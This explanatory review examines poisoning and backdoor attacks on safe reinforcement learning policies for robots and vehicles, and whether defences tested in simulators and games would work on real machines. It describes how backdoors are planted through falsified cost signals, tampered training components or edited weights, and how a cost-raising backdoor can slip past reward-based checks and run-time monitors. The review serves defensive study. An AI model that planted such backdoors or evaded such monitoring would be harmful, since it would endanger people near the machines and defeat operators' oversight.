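# Do Poisoning Defences for Safe Reinforcement Learning Carry Over from Simulators to Real Robots and Vehicles?

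## Safe reinforcement learning, poisoning and the gap between simulator and machine

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number, the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what a robot or vehicle senses into its next action. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events. The policy must collect reward while keeping its expected cost under a set limit, the cost budget.

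Poisoning is tampering with training so that the finished policy misbehaves. An attacker may alter the training data, the reward or cost signals, the simulator, or the policy's weights (the numbers inside its neural network). Researchers have tested most proposed defences in simulators and video games. But the policies they hope to protect run on physical robots and vehicles, where floors get wet and sensors give wrong readings, and a defence that works in simulators or games may not work there.

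A delivery robot might have to carry parcels across a warehouse to a goal without entering the hazard areas that staff have marked on the floor. It would earn reward for moving towards the goal and reaching it, and incur a cost of 1 for every time step it spends inside a hazard.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states (where the robot, the goal and the hazards are), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a cost function, a distribution of starting states, and a limit d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. If rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at time step t, the task is to find the policy that solves

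maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the runs the policy might have. Many papers also multiply the terms at step t by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that later events count for less.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this formalism as the standard for the field in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They gave two reasons against the obvious alternative, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard. First, nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to cut through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not keep the robot within its limit while it is still learning.

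The limit applies to an average, which matters for a physical machine. With d = 25, a robot that avoids hazards in nine runs and spends 250 steps inside one in the tenth meets the limit exactly. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, which limit the probability of a high total cost, the average cost over the worst fraction of runs, or the expected cost in each separate state.

Most safe RL algorithms handle the limit with a penalty that moves during training. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost. A Lagrangian method looks for

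max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to raise this expression and changes λ in proportion to C(π) − d, without letting it drop below zero. λ therefore rises while the policy's cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a short cut through the hazards earns 20 units of reward and costs 60, a detour earns 14 and costs 10, and the budget is 25. At λ = 0 the short cut scores higher, so the robot takes it and exceeds the budget, which makes λ rise. Once λ passes 0.12, the detour scores higher. But the detour costs less than the budget allows, so λ falls until the robot returns to the short cut. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, observed this kind of oscillation around the limit in real training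 runs, and found that a PID controller, a feedback rule borrowed from control engineering, damped it. The best policy for the invented numbers is to take the short cut in 30% of runs and the detour in the rest, which has an expected cost of exactly 25 and is therefore safe by the CMDP's definition.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, along with their proposal. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) called it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe RL. It has three robots: Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each can be set to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a goal. The surroundings contain circular hazard areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and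 moving objects called gremlins. Car on the goal task closely resembles the delivery robot described above.

At each time step, the simulator assigns a cost of 1 if the robot has done anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the published experiments used a cost limit of d = 25, so a policy could act unsafely in 2.5% of time steps and still pass. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, which prevents the robot from memorising one good path.

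Across the 18 environments with constraints, the baseline was PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a cost penalty whose weight is adjusted during training, reduced the budget overrun to 2.6% of PPO's and kept 24% of its reward. On the legged robot, it kept none of the reward. A low cost can therefore mean that a robot has learned to avoid hazards or that it has hardly learned to walk, and distinguishing the two requires both the cost and reward scores.

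Safety-Gymnasium, the successor from Ji and colleagues at Peking University, replaced an abandoned software layer and added a race car, an ant-like robot, tasks with camera images as input, multi-agent tasks, and a pair of robotic hands with limits on how far certain finger joints may bend. The team ran 16 algorithms over 54 environments, again using a cost limit of 25 in their main comparisons. On tasks that reward speed but penalise excessive speed, PPO-Lagrangian, compared with PPO, cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%. The algorithms did badly on the harder navigation tasks. When a race car had to press buttons, all eight constrained algorithms in the single-agent comparison incurred costs of 1.2 to 5.2 times the limit and earned almost no reward.

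None of these runs included an attacker. A policy that exceeds its budget in Safety-Gymnasium may just have trained poorly, so a test of a poisoning defence needs a policy trained without poisoning for comparison. Neither suite is presented as a model of a particular machine. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by robotics problems but not exact simulations of them, and Ji and colleagues warn that their results may transfer only to a limited extent to complex real applications.

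### How poisoning gets in, and what it does

A warehouse operator may pay another firm to train a policy, or download a trained one and adapt it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume these two situations in *PNAct*, their study of attacks on safe RL. In both, the operator receives a file whose history it cannot fully check. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) describe that history as a supply chain that runs from public code and models through software components, the training run and packaging to deployment.

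Some policies learn offline, from recordings of earlier runs, and an attacker who can edit the recordings can change what the policy learns. An attacker can also tamper with the rewards or with the cost signal, a target specific to safe RL. With the invented numbers above, if the short cut appeared to cost 20 when it really cost 60, it would fit inside the budget of 25. The multiplier would fall to zero, the robot would learn to take the short cut every time, and the costs in the training log would stay within the limit.

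Attackers can also use the simulator and the software around it, which is harder to notice. Vyas and colleagues altered the component that stores recent experience during training, and any policy trained with that component acquired the hidden behaviour. In a second attack, they directly changed the weights of a finished policy. This required no training data and took minutes of computing time, compared with hours or days for training-time attacks.

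Some poisoning degrades a robot's behaviour generally, so that it wanders, arrives late or clips hazards on most runs. An ordinary acceptance test would probably expose this. With a backdoor, the policy behaves well until a trigger appears, such as a coloured patch in the camera image, a sensor value or a sequence of events, and then switches to behaviour the attacker chose. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instant triggers, which act in a single time step, from sequential ones, which unfold over several. According to *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), the sequence may run to tens or hundreds of steps, so a test that examines one observation at a time can miss it.

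Guo and colleagues define a successful backdoor in safe RL by three conditions. When the trigger is present, the expected cost must exceed both the limit and the policy's own cost without the trigger, and the reward must be at least as high as without it. When the trigger is absent, the cost must stay within the limit. With such a backdoor, the delivery robot would keep to the detour in every inspection but drive through the forklift lane when it saw a certain sign. It would still deliver the parcel, perhaps sooner, so anyone monitoring only deliveries would miss the problem.

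Poisoning also differs from an adversarial input attack, in which someone disturbs the sensor inputs of a policy that was trained without tampering, exploiting a weakness already in the network. The same misleading image may well also fool a second, cleanly trained copy of the policy, whereas a backdoor trigger should have little effect on a clean copy, because the response to it exists only in the poisoned weights. Defences against the two attacks overlap in places, but robustness to small sensor disturbances is not evidence that a policy has no backdoor.

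### Families of defence

The proposed defences fall into five families, and some methods combine two of them.

| Family | What the defender does | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Search for triggers | Tries out many candidate triggers to find any that make the policy fail | A simulator or test site; for some methods, the weights |
| Watch behaviour at run time | Compares the policy's actions or internal activity with those in clean runs | Calibration data: recordings believed to be clean |
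| Clean the inputs | Removes from each observation whatever clean observations do not contain | Clean observations |
| Retrain | Trains the policy further so that the trigger loses its effect | The weights, computing time and, for some methods, clean data |
| Certify | Proves a bound on how far a stated amount of poisoning can change the policy's actions or results | Control over training, and a limit on what the attacker could change |

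Who can use a defence depends on the requirements in the last column. A warehouse operator with a downloaded policy may have no clean data and no access to the weights. Chen and colleagues designed their method for that case. It searches through sequences of actions in a simulator and flags those that lower the policy's reward. In safe RL, this search can miss a backdoor of the kind Guo and colleagues describe, which raises cost without lowering reward. To find such a backdoor, it would also have to look for high cost.

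Yu and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that rely on unusual rewards, and they watch the policy's actions instead. If the training software is compromised, as in the first attack by Vyas and colleagues, retraining with the same software puts the backdoor back.

Certificates promise the strongest protection, but their scope is still narrow. *COPA* (2022) claims to be the first work to certify offline reinforcement learning in general against poisoning; earlier results dealt with altered rewards or simplified mathematical settings. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the sequential nature of the problem. Unlike an image classifier, which makes a single decision, a robot acts repeatedly, and an altered action changes its position and therefore everything it senses next. A proof has to account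 for these later effects.

### The sim-to-real gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the physical world, both in how things move and in sensor readings. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a particular policy's expected reward in simulation and its expected reward on the machine. A policy that tolerates differences between the two environments can have a small performance gap even where the reality gap is large. The same comparison applies to cost, except that only a real cost above the simulated one is dangerous.

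For the delivery robot, the gap between simulator and machine has ordinary causes. Parts of the floor have less friction than in the simulator, and a heavy parcel changes the robot's mass and braking distance. Contact is a particular problem because most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and simplify how surfaces stick and slip. Motors respond late, messages between components arrive late or not at all, and a weak battery reduces torque. Gears and wheels wear, so the robot in its second year differs from the one the engineers measured. The people walking through the warehouse don't follow the fixed patterns that simulated people usually do. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, also attributes the gap to the real machine reaching states that never came up in training.

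The cost signal depends on sensing. Safety Gym's default distance sensor loops over the list of objects in the scene and fills in their positions. A real laser scanner is affected by shiny surfaces, awkward angles and interference, and its errors depend on circumstances in ways that the usual simulated noise does not reproduce. Aljalbout and colleagues also point out that simulated rewards often use information, such as exact collisions, that is unavailable on a real robot. A simulator can always detect when the delivery robot has entered a hazard, but in the warehouse somebody must install a sensor to do this, and the recorded cost will be only as good as that sensor.

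Domain randomisation is one of the most widely used remedies. Engineers train the policy across many variants of the simulator, with different friction, masses, delays, lighting and sensor noise, in the hope that the real machine will resemble one of them. It has contributed to successes in legged walking and drone racing. Some benchmarks include a modest version. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers inject repeatable disturbances into a robot's commands, measurements and inertia. Domain randomisation protects only within the range of variants that the engineers included.

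These points bear on two separate questions. The first is whether the policy stays safe on the machine, meaning that its real expected cost remains under d when no attacker is present. Theory can bound that cost under stated assumptions, and hardware trials can measure it. The second is whether the defence still works on the machine, which showing that the policy is safe without an attacker does not establish.

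Yu and colleagues' monitor flags a run when its score passes the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty sets off a false alarm by design. That rate applies to runs like those used for calibration. If engineers calibrate the monitor in a simulator and the robot then drives on a worn floor with a noisy scanner, the monitor may flag clean runs much more often, even though the robot never enters a hazard. Calibrating across many randomised simulators would widen the range that counts as normal and reduce false alarms, but it would also make a backdoor harder to detect.

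The gap affects the attack too. Guo and colleagues assume that a trigger leaves the physics of the scene unchanged. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, where a trigger can be a few altered numbers. In a warehouse, the robot has to detect the trigger through a real camera or scanner, and it may fail to do so depending on the distance and lighting. A defence can then appear to stop an attack that would have failed anyway, so researchers running a hardware trial first have to show that the backdoor works on the undefended robot.

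## What simulated trials of poisoning defences measure

In a simulator, researchers can check that a backdoor works on the undefended policy before they test a defence, and they can repeat the test thousands of times without breaking anything. What they learn depends on what they measure, which for the three recent defences described below was mostly game scores, wins and correct alarms.

### What a Safety Gym score leaves out

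Safety Gym and its successor add up the costs in each episode and compare the average total with the limit. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticise this sum in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* because it treats rare, severe violations like frequent, mild ones. In their example, two agents try to approach the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. Their total costs are similar, but one agent stays in the zone for eight steps in a row, while the other never stays for more than three. Similarly, a delivery robot that clips the edge of a hazard on 20 separate occasions gets the same score as one that stops in the forklift lane for 20 steps.

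Eckel and colleagues propose a measure for the training phase called expected maximum consecutive cost steps. To compute it, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest value in each batch of episodes, and average these values over the batches. In a 1,000-step episode, the robot in the forklift lane would score 0.02, and the robot with 20 separate clips would score 0.001. The measure separates long violations from short ones but doesn't reflect force, so a full-speed collision that lasts a single step would also score 0.001.

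The Safety Gym score comes from standard runs with perfect cost labels, no attacker, no faulty sensors, and no delay between a command and the movement. Researchers who want to study poisoning have to add the attacker themselves.

### PNAct: a backdoor that raises the cost

Guo and colleagues did this with PNAct, the attack on safe RL whose definition of a successful backdoor was used in the previous section. Their attacker controls the training run and can later trigger the backdoor by altering the policy's input or rearranging the surroundings.

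The experiments used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks (CarGoal, PointGoal and AntGoal), in which a car, a simple point robot or an ant-like robot had to reach a goal among eight hazards and five vases. The vases normally stood in random places, and the trigger was one particular arrangement of all five. A person could set up this kind of trigger in a real warehouse by rearranging objects, without touching the robot's software or sensors. That is harder to do with the altered pixels used as triggers in many game experiments.

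Guo and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 and grouped the conditions of their definition into two tests, effectiveness and stealthiness. An attack is effective if the trigger pushes the cost over the limit. It is stealthy if the trigger does not lower the reward and the cost stays within the limit when the trigger is absent.

They trained 45 backdoored policies, covering three tasks, five poisoning rates and three safe RL algorithms that supplied the safe behaviour. The poisoning rates ranged from roughly one episode in 5 to one in 25. They averaged the results over 100 episodes. By their published figures, 40 of the 45 policies passed both tests, and four of the five failures occurred at the lowest poisoning rate. The table shows four of the policies that passed.

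| Task, safe RL algorithm and poisoning rate | Cost without trigger | Cost with trigger | Reward without trigger | Reward with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal, RCPO, 1 in 5 | 16.66 | 46.80 | 16.85 | 26.56 |
| PointGoal, RCPO, 1 in 5 | 24.00 | 42.03 | 13.94 | 22.70 |
| AntGoal, RCPO, 1 in 5 | 17.56 | 37.25 | 26.92 | 41.56 |
| PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian, 1 in 20 | 24.99 | 25.78 | 8.53 | 11.31 |

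The PPO-Lagrangian policy passed because its cost rose from just under 25 to just over 25. Costs varied so much between episodes (the published spreads are 28 and 31) that an average over 100 episodes is uncertain by roughly 3 in either direction. This policy may not have a working backdoor, so the count of 40 is probably slightly too high. The larger jumps in the table are much bigger than that uncertainty.

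Guo and colleagues also ran nine policies they had trained with the same safe RL algorithms but without poisoning. When they put the vases in the trigger arrangement, the average cost of these policies changed by at most 3.2. The arrangement itself is therefore not much more dangerous, and the extra cost comes from the backdoor.

Without the trigger, however, four of the nine clean policies exceeded the limit of 25, compared with only one of the 45 backdoored policies. A buyer who judged policies by average cost alone would therefore have rejected nearly half of the clean ones and accepted almost all of the backdoored ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that the backdoored policies stayed within the limit more often because their training method pushes the policy away from unsafe actions whenever the trigger is absent.

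The 2025 PNAct paper tested no defences and left them to future work. According to the paper, existing defences dealt with backdoors that lower the reward, and none covered backdoors that raise the cost. The three defences below all appeared in 2026, and none of their reported trials includes PNAct.

### Plan2Cleanse: searching a simulator for triggers

Plan2Cleanse, a method by Chen and colleagues, needs only a simulator to run the suspect policy in. Its main tests are contests in which two simulated humanoids, or two four-legged "ants", each try to reach a goal. The backdoored player competes normally until its opponent makes a certain sequence of movements, then fails.

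To find such sequences, the method takes the opponent's part and looks for the actions that hurt the suspect policy most. It gives each sequence of opponent actions the score

Q = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (−rₜ)],

where rₜ is the suspect policy's reward at step t. A high Q means that the policy did badly. The method builds a tree in which each branch is a sequence of actions, and it extends the most damaging branches more often than the others. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, is familiar from programs that play board games.

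Movements are continuous, so the method cannot list every action. It divides the range of actions into cells around those it has already tried. It sometimes samples an action from anywhere in the range, and otherwise samples from the cell with the highest score so far. Finally, it replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause failure. In the Humanoid contest, failure means that the player falls. In the Ant contest, it means a return far below what 500 random sequences produced.

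Chen and colleagues repeated the search from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes each. In the Humanoid contest, Plan2Cleanse found a trigger in 99.7% of searches, compared with 60.9% for PolicyCleanse, an earlier method from 2023, and 3.0% for random search. In the Ant contest, Plan2Cleanse succeeded in 94.6% of searches, but random search succeeded in 58.6%, so the triggers there were much easier to find. A third test used a simulated mobile phone network with backdoors that rarely responded to their triggers. Plan2Cleanse found these in 73.5% of searches and PolicyCleanse in 12.1%. Plan2Cleanse reported no triggers in clean policies.

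A sequence that makes a robot fall was not necessarily planted by an attacker, since clean policies have weaknesses too. Because Chen and colleagues had built the backdoors, they could compare the sequences they found with the planted triggers. The found sequences were closer to the triggers than clean movements were, in every environment and on all three distance measures.

The method can also protect a policy while it runs. When an opponent's action falls in a region that the earlier search marked as dangerous, a planner simulates 500 short continuations from the current position and replaces the policy's action with the one that leads to the highest reward. Under attack, the planner raised the backdoored humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean policy without the planner won 47.0%, so part of the gain may come from looking ahead rather than from countering the backdoor. Looking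 ahead would presumably help a clean policy as well. Giving it the same planner in a trial could separate the two effects. In the Ant contest, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3%, below PolicyCleanse's 40.3%.

Looking ahead takes time. Each correction in the two contests needed about 2,000 simulator steps. Chen and colleagues report the delay only for the phone network, where a correction needed about 50 steps and took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. That is longer than the 20 milliseconds a robot has for each decision if it makes 50 a second.

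For a physical robot, the simulator's accuracy is a more serious concern. Chen and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate moderate errors because it looks only a few steps ahead and only compares options with each other. This is plausible when an error affects all the options equally. But a simulator that overestimates the grip of a warehouse floor would make sharp turns look better than they are, with little effect on how it rates gentle ones.

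The robustness trials changed the reward, first by adding random noise and then by replacing it with a single +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Detection stayed high in both cases, and the noisy trials produced no false detections in 100,000 episodes. These results show that the method tolerates a poor reward signal. However, no trial gave the planner a simulator with different friction, masses or delays from the environment in which the policy ran, so the trials did not test the claim or show how well the method works when the simulator's physics are wrong.

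Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search cannot cover every sequence and may miss rare triggers. They recommend repeating it from different random starting points.

### BehaviorGuard: measuring drift from clean runs

BehaviorGuard does not look for triggers. Yu and colleagues start from the observation that a backdoored policy distributes its action probabilities differently from a clean one, and they measure the difference while the policy runs. At each time step, the method computes a drift score,

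BDSₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²,

where pₜ,ₖ is the probability that the policy now gives to action k, μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a policy gave "turn left" a probability of 0.20 on average in clean runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it now gives 0.40, it is four standard deviations away, and this action alone adds 8 to the score.

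The method scores each run by combining its average drift with the share of time steps whose drift would be unusual in clean runs. It raises an alarm when the score passes the 95th percentile for clean runs.

If the drift is too high for five consecutive steps, a separate rule gives the method a 50% chance of replacing the policy's action with a reference action. For a single agent, the reference is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. At step 312, for example, the method uses whatever the policy usually did at step 312, regardless of the current situation. This may be good enough in an Atari game, where episodes begin in similar ways. In a warehouse, the parcels, people and routes change between deliveries, so the usual action at step 312 might steer the robot into a shelf.

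Yu and colleagues measure detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen backdoored case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. BehaviorGuard scored above 0.90 on four Atari games. In Breakout, the trigger reduced the average score from 445 to 33, and the defence raised it to 518. In Seaquest, the trigger reduced the score from 1,663 to 141, and the defence raised it to 1,656. Without a trigger, the defended policies scored about as well as the undefended ones.

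BehaviorGuard also did well against attacks designed to avoid obvious signs. Yu and colleagues compare results across games using a recovery rate, where 1 means the policy regained its clean performance. Against an attack that limits how far it changes the rewards during training, BehaviorGuard reached 1.09, compared with 0.72 for SHINE, a 2024 defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy. Calibrating BehaviorGuard and running 1,000 defended episodes took 35 minutes in total, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE.

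Detection was harder in contests between several agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on its opponents and its action probabilities vary even when nobody is attacking. With drift alone, AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.84 in three competitive games, and a threshold that flagged 1% of clean episodes caught only about half of the triggered ones. Yu and colleagues added a measure of how abruptly the drift changes over time, which raised AUROC to at least 0.96. People and forklifts would cause similar variation in a warehouse, though they behave less predictably than simulated opponents.

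The method depends on having clean runs, and which policy produced them matters. Yu and colleagues say that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present. To detect that drift, a defender needs recordings from a policy known to be clean. A warehouse operator who has only the downloaded policy can record only that policy. If it is backdoored, its drift would be treated as normal, and the operator could detect only the additional drift that comes with the trigger.

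Yu and colleagues name the method's reliance on clean baselines and its simple reference actions as limitations. They expect that it may need recalibration when opponents or policies change, and they have not yet tested it against an attacker who deliberately keeps drift low. They list continuous actions as future work, although the competitive games already use them. Continuous actions matter for robots because robots usually control their motors with continuous commands.

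### PolicyGuard: flagging unfamiliar steps

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) aim to judge each time step as it happens, before the robot carries out a harmful action. Their defender can see the policy's observations and actions, but not its weights or action probabilities. The defender can also record normal behaviour in a clean environment.

The method first collects 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in the clean environment. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, turns each pair of observation and action into a short list of numbers. A Gaussian process then learns to predict the final reward from these numbers. This statistical model gives each prediction a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is and grows with distance from familiar examples.

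PolicyGuard uses only the variance. If the robot suddenly drives through a hazard it has always avoided, that pair of observation and action will be unlike any in the recordings, and the variance should rise. Guo and Huang argue mathematically that the variance for normal steps shrinks towards zero as the number of clean episodes grows. Their argument assumes that normal steps come from the same distribution as the recordings, which can stop being true when the robot moves from a simulator to a real machine.

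The model was built for complete episodes, but a defender mid-episode doesn't know how the episode will end. Guo and Huang therefore join the steps so far to endings from recorded episodes. They compute the variance of the current step for each ending and average the middle half of the results. Accuracy dropped noticeably with fewer than 64 endings.

PolicyGuard's AUROC averaged 0.856 across three Atari games and 0.859 across four contests between simulated robots. An older method, STRIP, did better on the Atari games, with 0.900, but it needs the policy's action probabilities. When the attacker instead attached a separate harmful program to the policy and switched to it once the trigger appeared, STRIP did no better than guessing, while PolicyGuard averaged 0.868 on the Atari games and 0.878 on the contests.

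An AUROC of this size still allows many errors. In a further test with a recent attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would get a false alarm about once a second. False alarms would also make up a much larger share of all alarms in operation than in the experiments, where Guo and Huang drew their test steps evenly from clean and backdoored policies. If one step in a thousand were triggered, only about one alarm in 135 would be genuine at the Pong rates. An operator could require several alarms in a row before stopping the robot, but this would slow the reaction.

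The recordings would also be harder to collect outside a simulator. At ten decisions a second, 20,000 episodes of 200 steps would take about 111 hours of continuous driving, plus the time to reset the robot between episodes. All of the driving would have to happen where the operator could be sure no trigger was present.

Guo and Huang tested two complications that matter for physical machines: random noise in the observations and an adaptive attacker. Detection held up to a noise level of 0.2 and then dropped significantly. The adaptive attacker knew the defence and adjusted the harmful actions until they looked normal to the model. In the two contests tested, the backdoor did not take hold until the attacker had poisoned more than 40% of the training data, twice the usual rate. Beyond that point, the policy played worse without the trigger, and its uncertainty scores rose well above normal.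 This result is encouraging, but it covers one adaptive strategy, and another might do better.

### Comparing the three defences

| Defence | Test environments | What it needs | Attacks faced | Effect on clean performance | Limits its authors report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues | Humanoid and Ant contests; a simulated phone network; Pong and Breakout | A simulator; no weights or clean data | Opponents' movements; radio signal patterns; image patches | Atari scores unchanged | May miss rare triggers; the definition of failure depends on the task |
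| BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues | Four Atari games; three contests between simulated robots; cooperative team tasks | Clean runs and action probabilities; no retraining | Image patches, single or in sequence; opponents' and teammates' movements; attacks with limited reward changes | Atari scores slightly higher; win rates within 2.3 percentage points | May need recalibration when conditions change; no test against attackers who minimise drift |
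| PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang | Three Atari games; four contests between simulated robots | A clean environment and 20,000 episodes; no weights | Image patches; opponents' movements; attached harmful programs; one adaptive attack | Measured as false alarms: about 10% of clean steps in Pong and Breakout | Accuracy drops with strong observation noise or too few borrowed endings |

The three defences cannot be ranked by their reported numbers. Plan2Cleanse's 99.7% is the share of searches that found at least one trigger before deployment. BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard both report AUROC, but BehaviorGuard scores whole runs, while PolicyGuard scores single steps and so has less data for each score. None of the three papers compares its method directly with the others. Guo and Huang considered Plan2Cleanse but judged that it did not fit their setting.

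Results for older defences also differ from one paper to the next. Chen and colleagues wanted to include SHINE in their Atari comparison. They ran its official code, tried to tune the settings and exchanged several emails with its first author, but they could not reproduce the published performance. They compared Plan2Cleanse with other methods instead.

In the trials by Yu and colleagues, SHINE was the strongest defence on Breakout and Space Invaders, where the defended policies scored higher under attack than the original policy did when not attacked. Guo and Huang report AUROC values of 0.81 to 0.84 for SHINE on Atari games, in most cases somewhat lower than PolicyGuard's.

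These findings don't strictly contradict each other. Chen and colleagues used a different attack from the other two teams, ended each game of Pong at the first point and cut Breakout off after 550 steps. Yu and colleagues measured game scores, while Guo and Huang measured detection. The failure to reproduce SHINE suggests that the original results depend on details that the published code and settings do not fully specify, though it does not show that those results were wrong.

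As with SHINE, results for a 2022 defence that filters observations differed between trials. It kept 94% of the clean Breakout score in the trials by Chen and colleagues and 48% in those by Yu and colleagues. If a change of experimental setup within one Atari game can make this much difference, a result from a game is weak evidence of how well a defence would work on a warehouse robot.

### Known triggers, many repeats and little measured cost

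Simulation still has advantages that will be hard to match in hardware trials. The researchers planted the triggers, so they know exactly when each backdoor should respond and can tell a missed trigger from a false alarm. They can run the same scene with and without the trigger and attribute the difference to the backdoor, as Guo and colleagues did with the vases. They can also let a simulated humanoid fall thousands of times without damaging a real robot.

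*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how many trials researchers can run in simulation. It used 14,664 simulated cases to study how common training techniques affect backdoors. These techniques help a network keep learning, and developers don't usually choose them for security. The main experiment alone had 9,024 cases, covering every combination of two kinds of attacker, eight training setups, 47 backdoor tasks, four attack methods and three random seeds.

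When the attacker added the backdoor to an already trained policy, most of the techniques weakened the backdoor. But one, sharpness-aware minimisation, raised the attack success rate on simulated robot tasks from 17.8% to 32.6%, and combining several techniques raised it to as much as 41.8%. A defence that works on policies from one training setup may therefore face a stronger backdoor in a policy from another. Finding this on physical robots would have taken thousands of trials.

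Repeating a trial many times does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Of the attack and three defences described in detail above, only the attack, PNAct, was evaluated by measuring safety cost against a budget, and the PNAct paper tested no defence. The three defences were evaluated by detection rates, game scores, wins and data rates. Plan2Cleanse has a rule that counts a fall as a failure, which is the closest any of the three comes to measuring physical safety. Chen and colleagues used that rule to confirm triggers, but judged the protected policy by how often it won.

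A search for low reward can miss a backdoor of this kind. Plan2Cleanse might even search in the wrong direction for PNAct's trigger, which raised the reward in nearly every published case. Chen and colleagues say that a defender can replace the reward with another signal, such as safety violations.

BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard do not depend on a fall in reward. Both might well flag a car that normally avoids hazards but suddenly drives through them. But a clean policy under a budget of 25 also spends some steps inside hazards, and the clean recordings would include them. Each defence would have to distinguish a deliberate short cut from the violations the budget allows.

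## What theory says about carrying a safety result to a real machine

A delivery robot that stays within its cost budget in a simulator may exceed it in the warehouse, and further simulated runs cannot show by how much. Engineers can use theory to bound the excess if they know how far the simulator's predictions are from what the machine does. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves such a bound for safe RL. The proof doesn't consider an attacker, but it shows exactly what must match between simulator and machine, and therefore what an attacker could break.

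### A bound on the real cost

The bound uses discounted costs, with the cost at step t weighted by γᵗ. For a fixed policy, V(s) is the expected total discounted cost of running it on the real machine from state s.

Suppose a run begins in the simulator and switches to the real world after t steps. The expected total is the real cost if the switch comes at the start, and the simulated cost if it never comes. If the switch is delayed by one step, the next state comes from the simulator instead of the real world, but the robot still continues in the real world afterwards. The delay therefore changes the expected total by γᵗ⁺¹ times the difference in V between the simulated and the real next state.

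A constant L, called the Lipschitz constant, limits this difference. It is the most that V can change per unit of distance between two states, so if the two next states are a distance D apart, their values differ by at most L × D. Adding up all the delays gives a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). The result is

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × D̄,

where D̄ is the average distance between simulated and real next states. The average covers the states and actions that the policy encounters in the simulator, with earlier steps counting for more. If next states are partly random, "distance" means the smallest average displacement that would turn the simulated distribution into the real one (the Wasserstein distance). With domain randomisation, the simulated cost and D̄ are also averages over the simulator variants.

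If, to use invented numbers, γ is 0.99, L is 1 and D̄ is 0.05, the multiplier γL/(1 − γ) is 99 and the bound adds 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 to the simulated cost. A policy with a simulated cost of 22 is then guaranteed a real cost of at most 26.95. This exceeds a budget of 25, so the bound does not show that the policy is safe, though it may well be. To guarantee a real cost of at most 25, engineers would need a simulated cost of at most 20.05, or a simulator with an average error of at most about 0.03.

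This budget of 25 is looser than Safety Gym's. With γ at 0.99, a robot that is unsafe at every step accumulates a discounted cost of 100, so a budget of 25 lets it be unsafe for a quarter of the time, weighted by the discount. Safety Gym's undiscounted limit allows 2.5% of steps. Raising γ to look further ahead also weakens the bound. At 0.999, the same simulator error adds 49.95.

L is harder to determine than γ, which the engineers choose. If they measure distance in metres, L = 1 means that moving the robot by a metre changes its expected future cost by at most 1. Near the edge of the forklift lane, a shift of a few centimetres may determine whether the robot spends its next 50 steps inside a hazard, so L could be far higher. With L = 10, the invented case would add 49.5 to the simulated cost instead of 4.95.

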